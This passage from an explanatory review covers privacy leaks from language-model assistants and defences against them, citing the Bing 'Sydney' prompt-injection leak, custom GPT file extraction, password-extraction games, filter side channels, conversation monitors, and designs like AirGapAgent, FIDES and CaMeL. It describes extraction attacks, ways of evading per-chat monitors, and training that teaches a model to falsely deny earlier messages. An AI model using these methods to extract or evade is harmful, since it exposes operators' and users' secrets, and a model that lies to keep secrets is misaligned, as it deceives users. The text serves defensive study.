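The rates may overstate how often a real business would succeed if it knew nothing about the customer. Gomaa and colleagues wrote each attack using the user's profile, so the outside agent always asked about something that existed. However, *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which uses the same benchmark to test defences, explains that the outside agent gives up an attempt after a few turns if the assistant resists, so a more persistent agent might get further. The models are from 2025, and newer ones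 may do better or worse.

A second benchmark gives some reason to doubt that agents must leak information to be useful. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 160 workplace scenarios in which three to five agents have to pool information through public or private messages. Each agent has an explicit list of which facts it may share and which it must keep private. With a basic prompt, 30.9 percent of scenarios across six models contained at least one serious violation, such as publicly announcing which employee was on protected leave.

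The researchers then had the model set out what every other participant knew and wanted before each message. The share of scenarios with violations fell to 12.8 percent. On GPT-4o, the average violation rate fell from 9.2 to 1.9 percent, while the score for sharing permitted facts rose from 0.44 to 0.52 out of 1.

A model can also have a low violation rate because it communicates badly. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate with the basic prompt, at 1.5 percent, but it sometimes sent messages in the wrong format or to the wrong name. The agents in these scenarios also had a list of their secrets. The assistants in ConVerse had to work out which details to keep private from emails that mixed useful and private information, which is closer to a real mailbox.

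### Leaks from public products

All these tests used invented secrets. In two well-documented cases from 2023, chatbots in public products gave real secrets directly to the users who asked.

Microsoft unveiled a chatbot for its Bing search engine in February 2023. The chatbot's hidden instructions leaked a day later, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023), a copy of an Ars Technica report. Vice reports that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, obtained them by typing a prompt injection into the chat. The extracts Willison quotes include a rule against revealing the internal name "Sydney" and another describing the rules as "confidential and permanent". Bing's chatbot therefore disclosed its instructions despite being told to keep them secret, whereas the models in the controlled tests by Zhang and colleagues had no such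 instruction.

A model can make up a convincing system prompt, but this case is solid because Microsoft confirmed that the rules were real, as BGR and TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* both report. BGR adds that Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, called them part of "an evolving list of controls". Microsoft also told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020 (Fortune, 2023). These reports don't confirm every word of the published text. The known harm was small because the instructions described how the product should behave and contained no customer data.

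The second case involved material that belonged to customers. In November 2023, OpenAI let subscribers build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, by writing instructions and uploading files for the chatbot to consult. Within days, The Decoder (2023) reported that other users could download those files by asking for them. Tech.co described two people who separately obtained builders' instructions and source files with plain requests, and named a search-engine strategist as one of the builders affected. WIRED reported that security researchers had also extracted instructions and files, and that experts thought personal or proprietary information could be at risk.

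OpenAI's position was less clear than Microsoft's. The Decoder could not establish whether the downloads were a fault or an intended feature. But OpenAI in effect acknowledged that the files were exposed when it began warning builders that conversations might include the contents of their files, and that users could download files if the GPT could run code. InfoQ (2024) later reported that researchers had retrieved the instructions and files of most of the custom GPTs they tried in a systematic test. It also reported that the security firm Adversa AI had obtained prompts and uploaded documents, and that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerability.

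The harm these reports establish is a loss of control over instructions and files, some of which builders regarded as the core of their product. They warn of exposed personal data but do not identify anyone harmed by it. They also do not give the number of builders who had uploaded something private, which matters because a builder who had uploaded a public textbook lost nothing by its exposure.

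Neither case gives a leak rate, which would require both the number of leaks and the number of attempts. Reports include only the leaks that somebody noticed and published. Students and researchers publish readily, but someone who wanted the data for fraud or a competing product would keep quiet. People rarely report failed attempts. OpenAI put the number of custom GPTs at three million by January 2024, but that figure doesn't measure how often people tried to extract information from them.

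The companies are better placed to count leaks because they can keep records of the conversations and search them for replies that copy the hidden instructions or an uploaded file. A leak like the one from Jarvis would be harder to count, since an assistant that summarises an email for a stranger produces the same kind of text as one that summarises it for its owner. To tell the two apart, the company would have to know what the owner wanted each correspondent to see.

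## Tests of refusal training, filters and query monitoring

An assistant often needs the private information it is supposed to protect, so many operators give the model access to that information and try to prevent leaks. They can train the model to withhold it, filter messages, or monitor how people use the service. All of these defenses can obstruct honest users as well as attackers. Tests therefore have to measure both effects, because an assistant that refused every request would pass any test that counted only failed attacks.

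### Ranking instructions by who gave them

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) blamed jailbreaks, prompt injections and leaked system prompts on models often giving a stranger's instructions the same priority as the operator's. To fix this, the OpenAI team trained a model to rank instructions by source. The operator's system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank web pages and other text the model fetches.

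The model still has to follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones. To teach this, the researchers split up requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and placed the parts at different levels. They trained the model to respond as if the operator had made the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. A car dealer's chatbot trained this way should therefore speak Spanish if a customer asks, but ignore an instruction to sell him a car for a dollar.

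The model learned to refuse requests for its system prompt or any key inside it, but to answer basic questions, such as whether it could browse the web. This kind of training can teach a model to keep a secret by saying something false. In one training example, the correct response to a question about the start of the conversation was to deny that there had been any earlier message.

Wallace and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one trained with these examples and one without. They report that the training improved resistance to system-prompt extraction by 63 percent. It also improved resistance to jailbreaks and requests for passwords, although they had deliberately left both out of the training examples. Describing the hierarchy in the system prompt was much less effective than training.

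Some of the scoring favoured the defence. In one password test, a reply counted as a leak only if it contained the exact password, so a disguised copy would have counted as a successful defence. The messages in the password tests came from public games in which players had attacked other defences, so no attacker was adapting to the new model.

The drawbacks for users were small in these tests. General ability hardly changed, but the trained model refused more harmless questions about its system prompt and more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks.

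Providers now train models to rank instructions in this way, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Ordinary training data reinforces the ranking, because models in recorded conversations almost always obey the system prompt. The protection depends on the software around the model labelling each piece of text correctly, since the model gives more weight to anything labelled as privileged. If an assistant answers strangers and the software passes their chat messages to the model as user messages, those messages have the same rank as messages from the owner.

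*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that earlier published methods stop at three or four levels and treat all violations as equally serious. It proposes five levels, with heavier penalties for violations at the top. Providers do not appear to have published figures on how well the hierarchy alone protects secrets in current models, and the 2024 results are too old to use instead. In the Spore experiments described earlier, disguised requests often succeeded where open ones failed, which suggests that refusal training still leaves large gaps.

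The hierarchy also applies only when instructions conflict. A request for a meeting time does not conflict with anything in the system prompt, so the model will answer it even if the answer helps someone infer the owner's illness.

### Training against a reader who draws conclusions

In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to consider what the other side could work out. The models act for someone in a negotiation, a dispute or an application. Each model has some facts it needs to share and others that the other side could exploit, such as the highest rent a tenant would pay.

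During training, the agent writes several replies to the same message. Another language model, which has not seen the private facts, reads each reply in its conversation and lists what it can infer about them. A judge compares this list with the real facts and gives each protected fact *i* a score *sᵢ* from 0 (not recoverable) to 1 (fully recoverable). The facts also have weights *wᵢ* of 1, 2 or 3, depending on how damaging their disclosure would be. The reward combines leakage with a score for progress on the task:

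leakage = (*w*₁*s*₁ + … + *w*ₘ*s*ₘ) / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₘ)

reward = usefulness − 0.5 × leakage

Training then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose a tenant's agent has to protect his maximum rent (weight 3) and the end date of his lease (weight 1). A reply that reveals only the date has a leakage of 0.25. Under this formula, the agent can trade secrecy for progress. A reply that fully achieves the task and reveals everything earns 0.5, while one that reveals nothing and makes a third of the possible progress earns 0.33. An operator with a secret that must never get out would need a different reward.

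| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin 8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

On the same test, leakage was 11.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 19.3 percent for GPT-5.5, both without this training. Telling models to be loyal roughly halved leakage from Llama but made no difference for Marin.

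In another run, Huang and colleagues removed the model that draws inferences and had the judge compare replies directly with the list of protected facts. Leakage from Qwen3 4B was 22.6 percentage points higher than with the full method. This is good evidence that a defence against inference should measure what a reader can conclude, as the theory of inferential adversaries suggests.

The training did not make the agents less useful in negotiations, and Qwen's scores on four tests of mathematics and stories did not fall. The agents also did not appear to lie instead of disclosing information. At most 3.1 percent of replies contained false or misleading statements, with similar rates before and after training. The remaining leaks typically occurred when an agent supported a legitimate request with a fact that nobody had asked for.

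The improvement may be smaller in other tests. Qwen and Llama kept more than 80 percent of their reduction in leakage when the opponent was Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. But on PrincipalBench, a test by another group, Qwen's leak rate fell only from 12.0 to 10.2 percent, although other kinds of disloyalty fell much more.

The leakage figures also cover one reply at a time and average over four attempts to draw inferences from it. When the researchers pooled the four attempts, they recovered 26 to 39 percent more facts than any one attempt did. An attacker could do the same and also ask more questions. The opponent in training never learned from the agent's replies, so the results don't show how the agents would do against someone who changes his approach.

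### Filters that match text or judge meaning

A filter works outside the model, so it can catch a secret the model fails to protect. The simplest filter compares each reply with the secret and blocks any match. It needs little computation and is predictable, but it misses disguised copies, as the experiments on system prompts showed. Other filters use a classifier or a second language model to judge whether a reply reveals the secret in any form. They can recognise some disguises, but their errors are harder to predict. Filtering can also make a model less useful, as redacting reasoning traces did.

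*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that tested such defences. Each defending team had to protect a random six-character string in the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B. Teams could add instructions to the prompt, write a short program to edit replies, and have a language model edit them. Thirty-nine teams submitted 72 defences, and the organisers accepted 44 after checking that the models still worked normally.

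Attacking teams could practise on each defence without limit, using random secrets, before trying to extract the real one. All 44 defences failed at least once, but only 4 percent of the 137,063 recorded chats led to a correct guess, and 30 of the 65 attacking teams never extracted a secret. Stopping most attempts was not enough against attackers who could keep trying. Many published defences weaken when attackers study them and adapt.

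All three winning defences put false secrets in the prompt as decoys. The decoys wasted attackers' time, but because they never changed, attackers eventually learned to recognise them. Six of the seven best defences used Llama 2, which followed instructions less reliably than GPT-3.5, the other model. One winning team explained that GPT-3.5 was harder to persuade but, once persuaded, could follow complicated instructions for disguising the secret. Zhang and colleagues had similarly found that Llama 2 could evade a filter that the much smaller Alpaca could not.

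The contest provides little evidence of how much the defences reduced the models' usefulness, because the organisers tested usefulness on exam questions unrelated to the secret and set a lenient threshold. Teams still ran into problems. One winning team let its second model correct only capital letters, because the model often made unwanted edits when given harder instructions.

### A game with 15,000 attackers

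Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) measured the drawbacks of defenses more carefully in *Gandalf the Red*. They work for Lakera, a security company that runs Gandalf, a public game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot. For five weeks in late 2024, they randomly assigned players to different models and tasks and varied the order of the middle levels. About 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts.

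The researchers then tested the defences on 1,000 ordinary chat requests and 60 borderline ones. The borderline requests, such as a question about how to keep a password safe, were harmless but resembled attacks. The table shows the results for GPT-4 as a general-purpose chatbot.

| Defence | Players who failed | Average prompts sent by successful players | Ordinary requests wrongly refused | Borderline requests wrongly refused |
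|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short instruction | 20% | 4.7 | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Short instruction and text matching | 43% | 16.4 | 3.4% | 26.3% |
| Short instruction and a second model as judge | 39% | 13.9 | 0.5% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction | 93% | 33.9 | 0.2% | 3.5% |
| Long instruction, text matching and judge | 78% | 86.6 | 1.9% | 26.3% |

The players who reached the combined defence had already beaten all the others, which is the only reason it looks weaker than the long instruction alone. In the general-purpose version of the game, 0.7 percent of all players got past the combined defence. The failures include people who lost interest, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than these players did.

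Text matching refused so many borderline requests because it also blocked any message containing "password" or "secret", a rule that would be impractical for an IT help desk. Pfister and colleagues warn against ranking the types of defence by these results because they put more work into the long instruction than into the judge. The judge was also the same model as the chatbot, so the same messages could fool both.

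Different kinds of defences complemented one another. When the researchers ran a set of the harder attacks through text matching, the judge and the long instruction, only 14.5 percent triggered all three. Narrowing the chatbot's task also helped. On GPT-4, players beat an average of 1.73 levels when the chatbot would discuss anything and 1.28 when it only summarised text.

Long instructions had drawbacks beyond causing refusals. Even when the model answered, they made its replies shorter and changed their content. They may also have created another way for passwords to leak. The passwords were ordinary English words, which sometimes appeared in unrelated replies. For GPT-4, this happened in 0.7 percent of replies with no protection and 5.0 percent under the long instruction. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 0.3 to 3.2 percent. Part of the increase could come from the choice of passwords,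 if some were more common words than others.

In the digit experiments by Fairoze and colleagues, models avoided the protected number, but here the protected word seems to have appeared more often. Either change could help an attacker who knows how the model normally writes, even if the model refuses every direct request.

### How a block reveals what it protects

A filter has to treat the secret differently from other text, and an attacker may be able to see the difference. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) studied filters that stop a model from repeating its training data. If such a filter is exact, any passage the model writes can't be in the training data. If the model doesn't write a passage that it would almost certainly have written without the filter, the filter probably blocked the passage because it is in the training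 data.

They tested this on GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with such a filter. They took code that a public project had added over several years and checked which parts Copilot could write with the filter on. It could write everything added after October 2021, so they concluded that its developers had last collected training data around then.

Researchers simulated a filter whose list of blocked text included 1,000 private cryptographic keys. The model behind the filter, GPT-Neo, had not been trained on the keys, so all the information about them came from the filter. The attack recovered about 90 percent of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries on average. Training the model with differential privacy would not have prevented the attack, because the filter would still use the original text.

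A filter on a short secret can leak much faster. Suppose it protects a four-digit code by blocking any reply that contains the whole code. An attacker who can make the model repeat numbers of his choice may need up to 10,000 attempts to find the one that the filter blocks. A stricter filter might block any two neighbouring digits of the code, such as 47, 71 and 12 for the code 4712. The attacker can then test all 100 pairs and join up the three that are blocked. The stricter filter catches more partial leaks, but it reduces the attacker's work by a factor of 100 and blocks harmless replies that contain those pairs.

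In the SaTML contest, some teams also used a defence to check whether a string was the real secret, without using up one of their limited guesses. Silently editing a reply instead of blocking it did not always help either. When a filter replaced characters from the secret, attackers could work out those characters from the changes to unrelated answers.

### Monitoring a whole conversation

A filter that checks each message separately can miss a secret that an attacker gathers through many small questions. A threshold strict enough to block any one of the replies to those questions would also block many harmless replies.

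Longer conversations were more successful in the SaTML contest. About 32 percent of the successful chats contained more than one message from the attacker, compared with 17.5 percent of the unsuccessful ones. Attackers may have continued the chats that were going well, so this doesn't prove that length itself helped. A few attackers split the extraction across separate chats, getting as little as one character from each, which would defeat a monitor that checks each conversation separately.

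In 2025, Pfister and colleagues tested a monitor that counts the messages a filter has blocked in a session and ends the session when the count reaches a limit. They applied it to successful sessions in which the final message had escaped all the filters. The attackers had usually failed several times before finding a message that worked. With the combined defence and a limit of three, the monitor would have stopped 75 percent of these sessions.

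How often the monitor locks out honest users depends on what they ask about. For GPT-4 with the combined defence, the filter wrongly refused 1.9 percent of ordinary requests and 26.3 percent of borderline ones. If the errors are independent, someone who sends 20 ordinary messages has about a 0.6 percent chance of reaching the limit, while someone who sends 20 borderline messages has a 93 percent chance. The monitor could suit a general chatbot, but at an IT help desk it would lock out most people who had a long conversation about passwords.

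This monitor counts blocked messages without measuring what the replies reveal together, so an attacker whose messages all look harmless never reaches the limit. Yan and Zhang's 2026 cache defence, described earlier, also counts across requests, but it looks for repeated guesses at the same text and would miss questions about a person's calendar. To detect such questions, a monitor would have to read all the replies together and estimate what they reveal about the secret. The opponent in *Loyal Agents* makes this estimate for a reply during training, but Huang and colleagues did not test it as a monitor. Such a monitor would also have to read the private facts, a drawback it shares with a model that redacts reasoning traces.

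### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack, and the monitor detects 95 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it will on average flag 0.95 attacks and 99.99 honest sessions. The share of alarms that are real is

0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.0094

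Only about one alarm in 106 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag no more than about one honest session in 10,500. Catching more attacks would barely help. If the monitor caught every attack but still flagged 1 percent of honest sessions, about one alarm in 101 would be real.

An operator could act only when a second monitor also flags the session. If the second monitor was as accurate as the first and their errors were independent, together they would catch 90 percent of attacks and flag about one honest session in 10,000, so nearly half of the alarms would be real. In practice, their errors would probably overlap, because both are likely to flag an unusual but innocent request.

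The base rate also determines how an operator can reasonably respond to an alarm. Closing every flagged account would shut out more than 100 honest users for each attacker removed. Having employees read the flagged conversations instead would expose the private messages of about 100 honest people for each attacker found. A milder response, such as withholding sensitive records for the rest of the session, does less harm when the alarm is false. The one-in-10,000 figure is only an illustration. The actual rate will differ between services, and an operator who doesn't know it can't work out how many alarms are real.

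### Rate limits and several accounts

A rate limit restricts how many messages a person can send and doesn't need to recognise an attack. It works best against attacks that need many queries. With a limit of 100 messages a day, recovering one of the keys in the filter simulation would take more than nine years. The same limit would give little protection in Gandalf, where players who beat GPT-4's long instruction needed an average of 34 prompts. Under the query bound explained earlier, a rate limit gives strong protection only if every possible reply reveals little.

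Rate limits can also miss most of the attacker's work. If the attacker first trains a decoder on his own account, as in the digit experiments, the operator of the victim's assistant can count only the last few messages.

An attacker can also open more accounts. With 100 accounts, the nine-year attack takes 34 days. Operators can make accounts harder to get, for example by requiring payment or proof of identity, but this also burdens honest customers and makes them hand over more personal data.

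The operator can instead look for patterns across all accounts, but this creates another leak. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues examined a defence for image classifiers that stores a fingerprint of every submitted image and rejects new images that are too similar. It aims to catch attackers who submit many slightly altered copies of a picture from different accounts. But anyone can find out whether somebody else has already submitted an image by submitting it and seeing whether the system rejects it. In a test with 1,000 submitted images and 1,000 new ones, this method correctly identified which group every image belonged to.

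They did not test a chatbot. However, a monitor that rejected questions similar to other customers' recent ones would have the same weakness. They suggest that the defence could wait for a randomly chosen number of similar queries before rejecting one, but did not test this.

For a personal assistant, the operator could instead limit the total number of questions that outsiders may ask about its owner. An attacker could not get around this limit by opening more accounts, but could use up the allowance and leave the owner's colleagues without answers.

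## Designs that withhold data or bound what replies can reveal

An operator can keep a secret out of the model's context, whereas refusal training, filters and monitors all leave it where the model can use it. If the secret isn't in the weights either, even a jailbroken model can only guess it. But the operator then has to decide what information to give the model before it answers, and some tasks require the secret.

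### Keeping data out of the context

As described earlier, a search that runs with the user's permissions keeps files he may not open out of the context. Lin and colleagues express the requirement roughly as follows:

*R*(*q*, *p*, *M*) ⊆ {*m* in *M* : *p* is in scope(*m*)}

Here *R* is the set of entries the search returns when person *p* asks question *q*, *M* is the whole memory, and scope(*m*) is the set of people currently allowed to see entry *m*. The condition must hold for every question.

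Like loose permissions, summaries are a weak point, because a summary of ten files can contain facts from one the reader isn't allowed to open. Lin and colleagues say such summaries need their own check, covering every entry that contributed to them.

When a system keeps track of those sources, deleting a little data can destroy many memories. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records which sources a model could see when it wrote each memory. Deleting a source makes every memory that depends on it unreadable. Deleting 1 percent of the turns destroyed 73.0 percent of the derived memories when the model summarised whole conversations, but only 3.8 percent when it summarised four turns at a time.

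Giving each user a separate store prevents leaks between users. Lin and colleagues report that a study called MemLeak traced such leaks to a shared search that returned other users' entries. In tests with made-up users, any one of three fixes blocked the leaks: splitting the store, filtering the search by owner, or checking the owner of each result before it reached the model. None of these fixes would have protected Daniel Varga, because his agent Jarvis searched only his own mailbox. To protect him, the software would have had to search with the outsider's access rights instead of Daniel's.

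Passwords and access keys are easier to withhold, because the model rarely needs to read them. The operator can store a key inside a tool. For example, when the model calls the tool to get a customer's latest invoice, the tool adds the key to its own request and returns only the invoice. No prompt can then extract the key, unless the tool repeats it in an error message. An attacker may still get the model to fetch someone else's invoice, so the tool has to check which user the request is for.

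A tool can also compare secrets without revealing them. Suppose a bank's chatbot verifies a caller's four-digit PIN by passing each attempt to a tool, which returns yes or no and locks the account after three failures. If the PINs are random, an attacker has a 0.03 percent chance of success, no matter how he words his messages.

Placeholders extend this approach to ordinary text. In MemPrivacy, another system that Lin and colleagues describe, software on the user's device replaces sensitive passages with labels such as "address" before sending the text to a model in the cloud. The device keeps the list that links labels to real values. The model can draft a letter using these labels, but it can't decide whether an address is close enough for a delivery. The software must also check who will read the reply before it restores the real values.

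All these methods have a problem when the task depends on the secret, as it does for the assistant that books meetings around its owner's medical treatment. A calendar tool can withhold the clinic's name, but the free hours still depend on the treatment. To make the offered times independent of the treatment, the assistant would have to offer times when the owner is at the clinic, or offer so few that the treatment never affects them.

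### Selecting data before the conversation starts

Permissions usually apply to whole files, but what an assistant should share depends on the task. Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, proposed having one language model select the data for each task and another talk to the outsider. The agent works in four steps:

1. The user sets a task, such as booking a restaurant table.
2. The first model reads the task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction. It decides, field by field, what is appropriate to share.
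3. The second model receives only the selected data and answers the outsider's questions.
4. If the outsider asks for something that the first model left out, the agent can ask the user for permission.

The first model never reads the outsider's messages, so he can't influence the selection. Even if he completely deceives the second model, he gets only the selected data.

Bagdasarian and colleagues at Google tested the design on the benchmark that Green and colleagues later reconstructed. In the attack, the outsider adds a false story to the question, such as an emergency that would justify sharing the data. The table compares AirGapAgent with a single model that has the whole profile. "Protected" is the share of inappropriate requests that failed to get the data, and "useful" is the share of appropriate requests that the agent answered correctly.

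| Model | Design | Protected, no attack | Protected, under attack | Useful, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Single model | 94.4% | 45.2% | 98.9% |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 97.2% | 96.7% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4 | Single model | 93.8% | 31.4% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 97.0% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | Single model | 88.9% | 34.8% | 87.1% |
| Mistral Large | AirGapAgent | 95.7% | 90.9% | 83.2% |

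One deceptive question extracted most of the private data from a single model, while AirGapAgent protected nearly all of it. The table covers the easier fields and tasks. On the full set, protection under attack was 93.2 percent for AirGapAgent with Gemini Ultra and 33.1 percent for the single model. Gemini Ultra also produced the labels for which requests were appropriate, which favours it over the other models. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may resist false stories better, but AirGapAgent withholds the data from its second model whether or not that model resists them.

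The remaining risk is that the first model may select data it should withhold. With Gemini Ultra on the full set, it always withheld religious beliefs and Social Security numbers when it should have, but it withheld age only 50 percent of the time and exercise habits 40 percent. The first model also needs a precise description of the task. When the researchers gave it only the general area, such as "recommend" instead of a request for film ideas, average protection fell from 96.8 to 68.6 percent without any attack, and protection for film ideas fell from 95.7 to 50.0 percent.

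Withholding a field doesn't stop someone from inferring it from another field. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address can give away a name, gender or ethnicity. Their tests allowed only one question per conversation, so they don't measure what an outsider could infer from a series of answers.

The design assumes that the user sets the task before the outsider makes contact. When a stranger writes to an email assistant first, there is no such task, and the stranger's stated purpose can't safely replace it. An operator could give the second model a minimal set of data for all unexpected messages, but the model would then have to refer many legitimate requests to the owner.

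### Rules that follow the data

Information-flow control leaves the data available but restricts where anything derived from it can go. The software attaches a label to each piece of data and combines the labels whenever the agent combines the data. Ordinary code then checks the labels against fixed rules, so the attacker's prompts can't create exceptions.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to data. A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read a piece of data, and text derived from two sources may go only to people on both lists. For example, if Daniel and a shop may read one email, and Daniel and a friend may read another, only Daniel may read a summary of both. A second label records whether the data came from a trusted source.

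FIDES applies two main rules before a tool call:

- A call with important consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it.
- A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

Software can't determine which parts of the context influenced a model's output, so the output inherits the labels of everything in that context. One confidential email could therefore block most of what the agent does afterwards. To avoid this, FIDES can store the email under a variable name. The main model receives only the name, which it can pass to a tool. To get a fact from the email, it queries a separate model that has no tools.

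CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, separates the work further. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, a privileged model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A quarantined model extracts facts from untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks the rules at each tool call. A planted instruction can change a value, such as an email address, but can't rewrite the plan. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before it runs, but CaMeL still checks the rules that depend on actual values or lists of readers.

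### The price of the rules, and the replies they miss

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks with planted attacks. Against a basic GPT-4o agent without rules, 152 attacks succeeded, and none did with the rules switched on. The table shows how many ordinary tasks the agents completed without attacks.

| Environment | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
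|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Chat | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, the basic agent completed an average of 84 percent of tasks without rules and 42 percent with them, while FIDES completed 50 percent. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, completing 68 percent of the travel tasks. Costa and colleagues also report a loss of only 6.3 percent compared with the basic agent, but that figure is for o1 with the rules off, so it reflects only the difficulty of working with variables.

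*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a 67 percent completion rate for CaMeL on the same benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes agents' task performance with CaMeL as comparable to their performance without it. Neither paper includes its own run of the benchmark.

These results concern planted instructions. Both systems are designed for trustworthy users, but in a query attack the user is the attacker. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, and Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output either. The systems would still give some protection to an assistant that answers strangers through an email tool, because sending the email is a tool call, but none to a chatbot that answers in its own window.

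Costa and colleagues say the software could check every action, which would include the final reply. An operator would then have to label each reply and identify its reader. Unlike a list of permitted destinations, such a rule could let a customer read his own records but not other people's.

A strict check on replies would also block useful ones. If only the owner may read a calendar entry about treatment, any meeting time chosen with that entry in the context is also restricted to the owner. The assistant can offer the time to others only if the owner allows an exception, and the rule no longer limits what the time reveals. FIDES can narrow an exception by restricting the form of the output, for example to yes or no, which carries at most one bit. But combining two yes-or-no labels produces another yes-or-no label, so the labels don't track the total number of bits revealed over a conversation.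 Costa and colleagues left output restrictions out of their AgentDojo tests.

The guarantee also covers only direct flows of data. An observer can still learn something from which tools an agent calls, in what order, and how quickly. In Tallam and Miller's example, the number of times a plan requests a web page equals a secret number, so the website's log reveals the secret. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee, under which secrets could not affect anything an outsider sees. They rejected it because an agent that had read a secret would have to stop using almost all tools with visible effects.

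### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy allows private data to affect a reply, but limits the effect mathematically. Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, give the standard definition. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be a system that answers with some randomness. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

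*P*(*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*) ≤ exp(ε) × *P*(*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*) + δ

Here exp(ε) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power ε. The privacy budget ε limits how much more likely any output can become when one record changes. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The term δ, usually tiny, allows for rare outputs that break this limit.

Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a woman's hospital record lists a certain illness, which is odds of 1 to 99. If δ is zero and ε is 1, no output can multiply those odds by more than 2.718, so they rise to at most 2.718 to 99, or about 2.7 percent. Unlike the limit in information censorship, which is an average, this one holds for every output and any attacker, whatever he believed at the start.

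If the hospital makes several releases, each with fresh randomness, the factors multiply and the values of ε add up.

| Releases at ε = 1 | Total ε | Highest possible suspicion, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 16.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 60.0% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.6% |

After ten releases, the simple bound allows the attacker to be nearly certain. The attacker may learn much less, but the hospital can no longer promise that. To keep the total ε at 1, it would have to make each release at ε = 0.1, which requires more noise.

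The promise covers only what the woman's own record adds to what an attacker can learn. If other patients' records show that nearly everyone at her workplace caught the illness, an attacker who knows where she works can suspect much more strongly that she caught it too, even if the hospital has removed her record.

### What counts as one person's data

A hospital database may hold everything about one patient in a single row, but text isn't divided by person. A person's phone number may appear in many documents, and one email may describe several people. Developers therefore have to choose what a differential privacy guarantee protects, and that choice matters as much as ε.

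Google's VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, has a differential privacy guarantee that protects sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than whole documents. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that ε is at most 2 and δ is at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. One sequence can hold several short documents, and a long document can spread over several sequences. Repeated sequences count separately, and the training data could include the same document up to seven times.

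At ε = 2, and ignoring the tiny δ, a 1 percent suspicion that a particular sequence was in the training data can rise to at most 6.9 percent. If seven sequences contain the same phone number, the combined ε is 14, and the bound allows a 1 percent suspicion to rise above 99.9 percent. The guarantee is therefore strong for a detail that appears once but almost meaningless when the detail appears many times. Removing duplicates before training would help, but the same detail can also appear in documents that otherwise differ.

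During training, the software calculates how each sequence would change the model's weights and shrinks any change above a fixed size. It then adds up the changes for about 518,000 sequences and adds random noise before updating the weights. The noise mostly hides details found in only one sequence, but the model can still learn patterns shared by many.

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about a million training passages. They gave the model 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model they compared did so for some passages. This is consistent with VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, though a test of long passages can miss memorised text as short as a phone number.

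The privacy came with a large loss of quality. The first three rows of the table come from Sinha and colleagues, and the last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), which measured how many of the factual claims in a model's text were correct.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
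| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Correct claims on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

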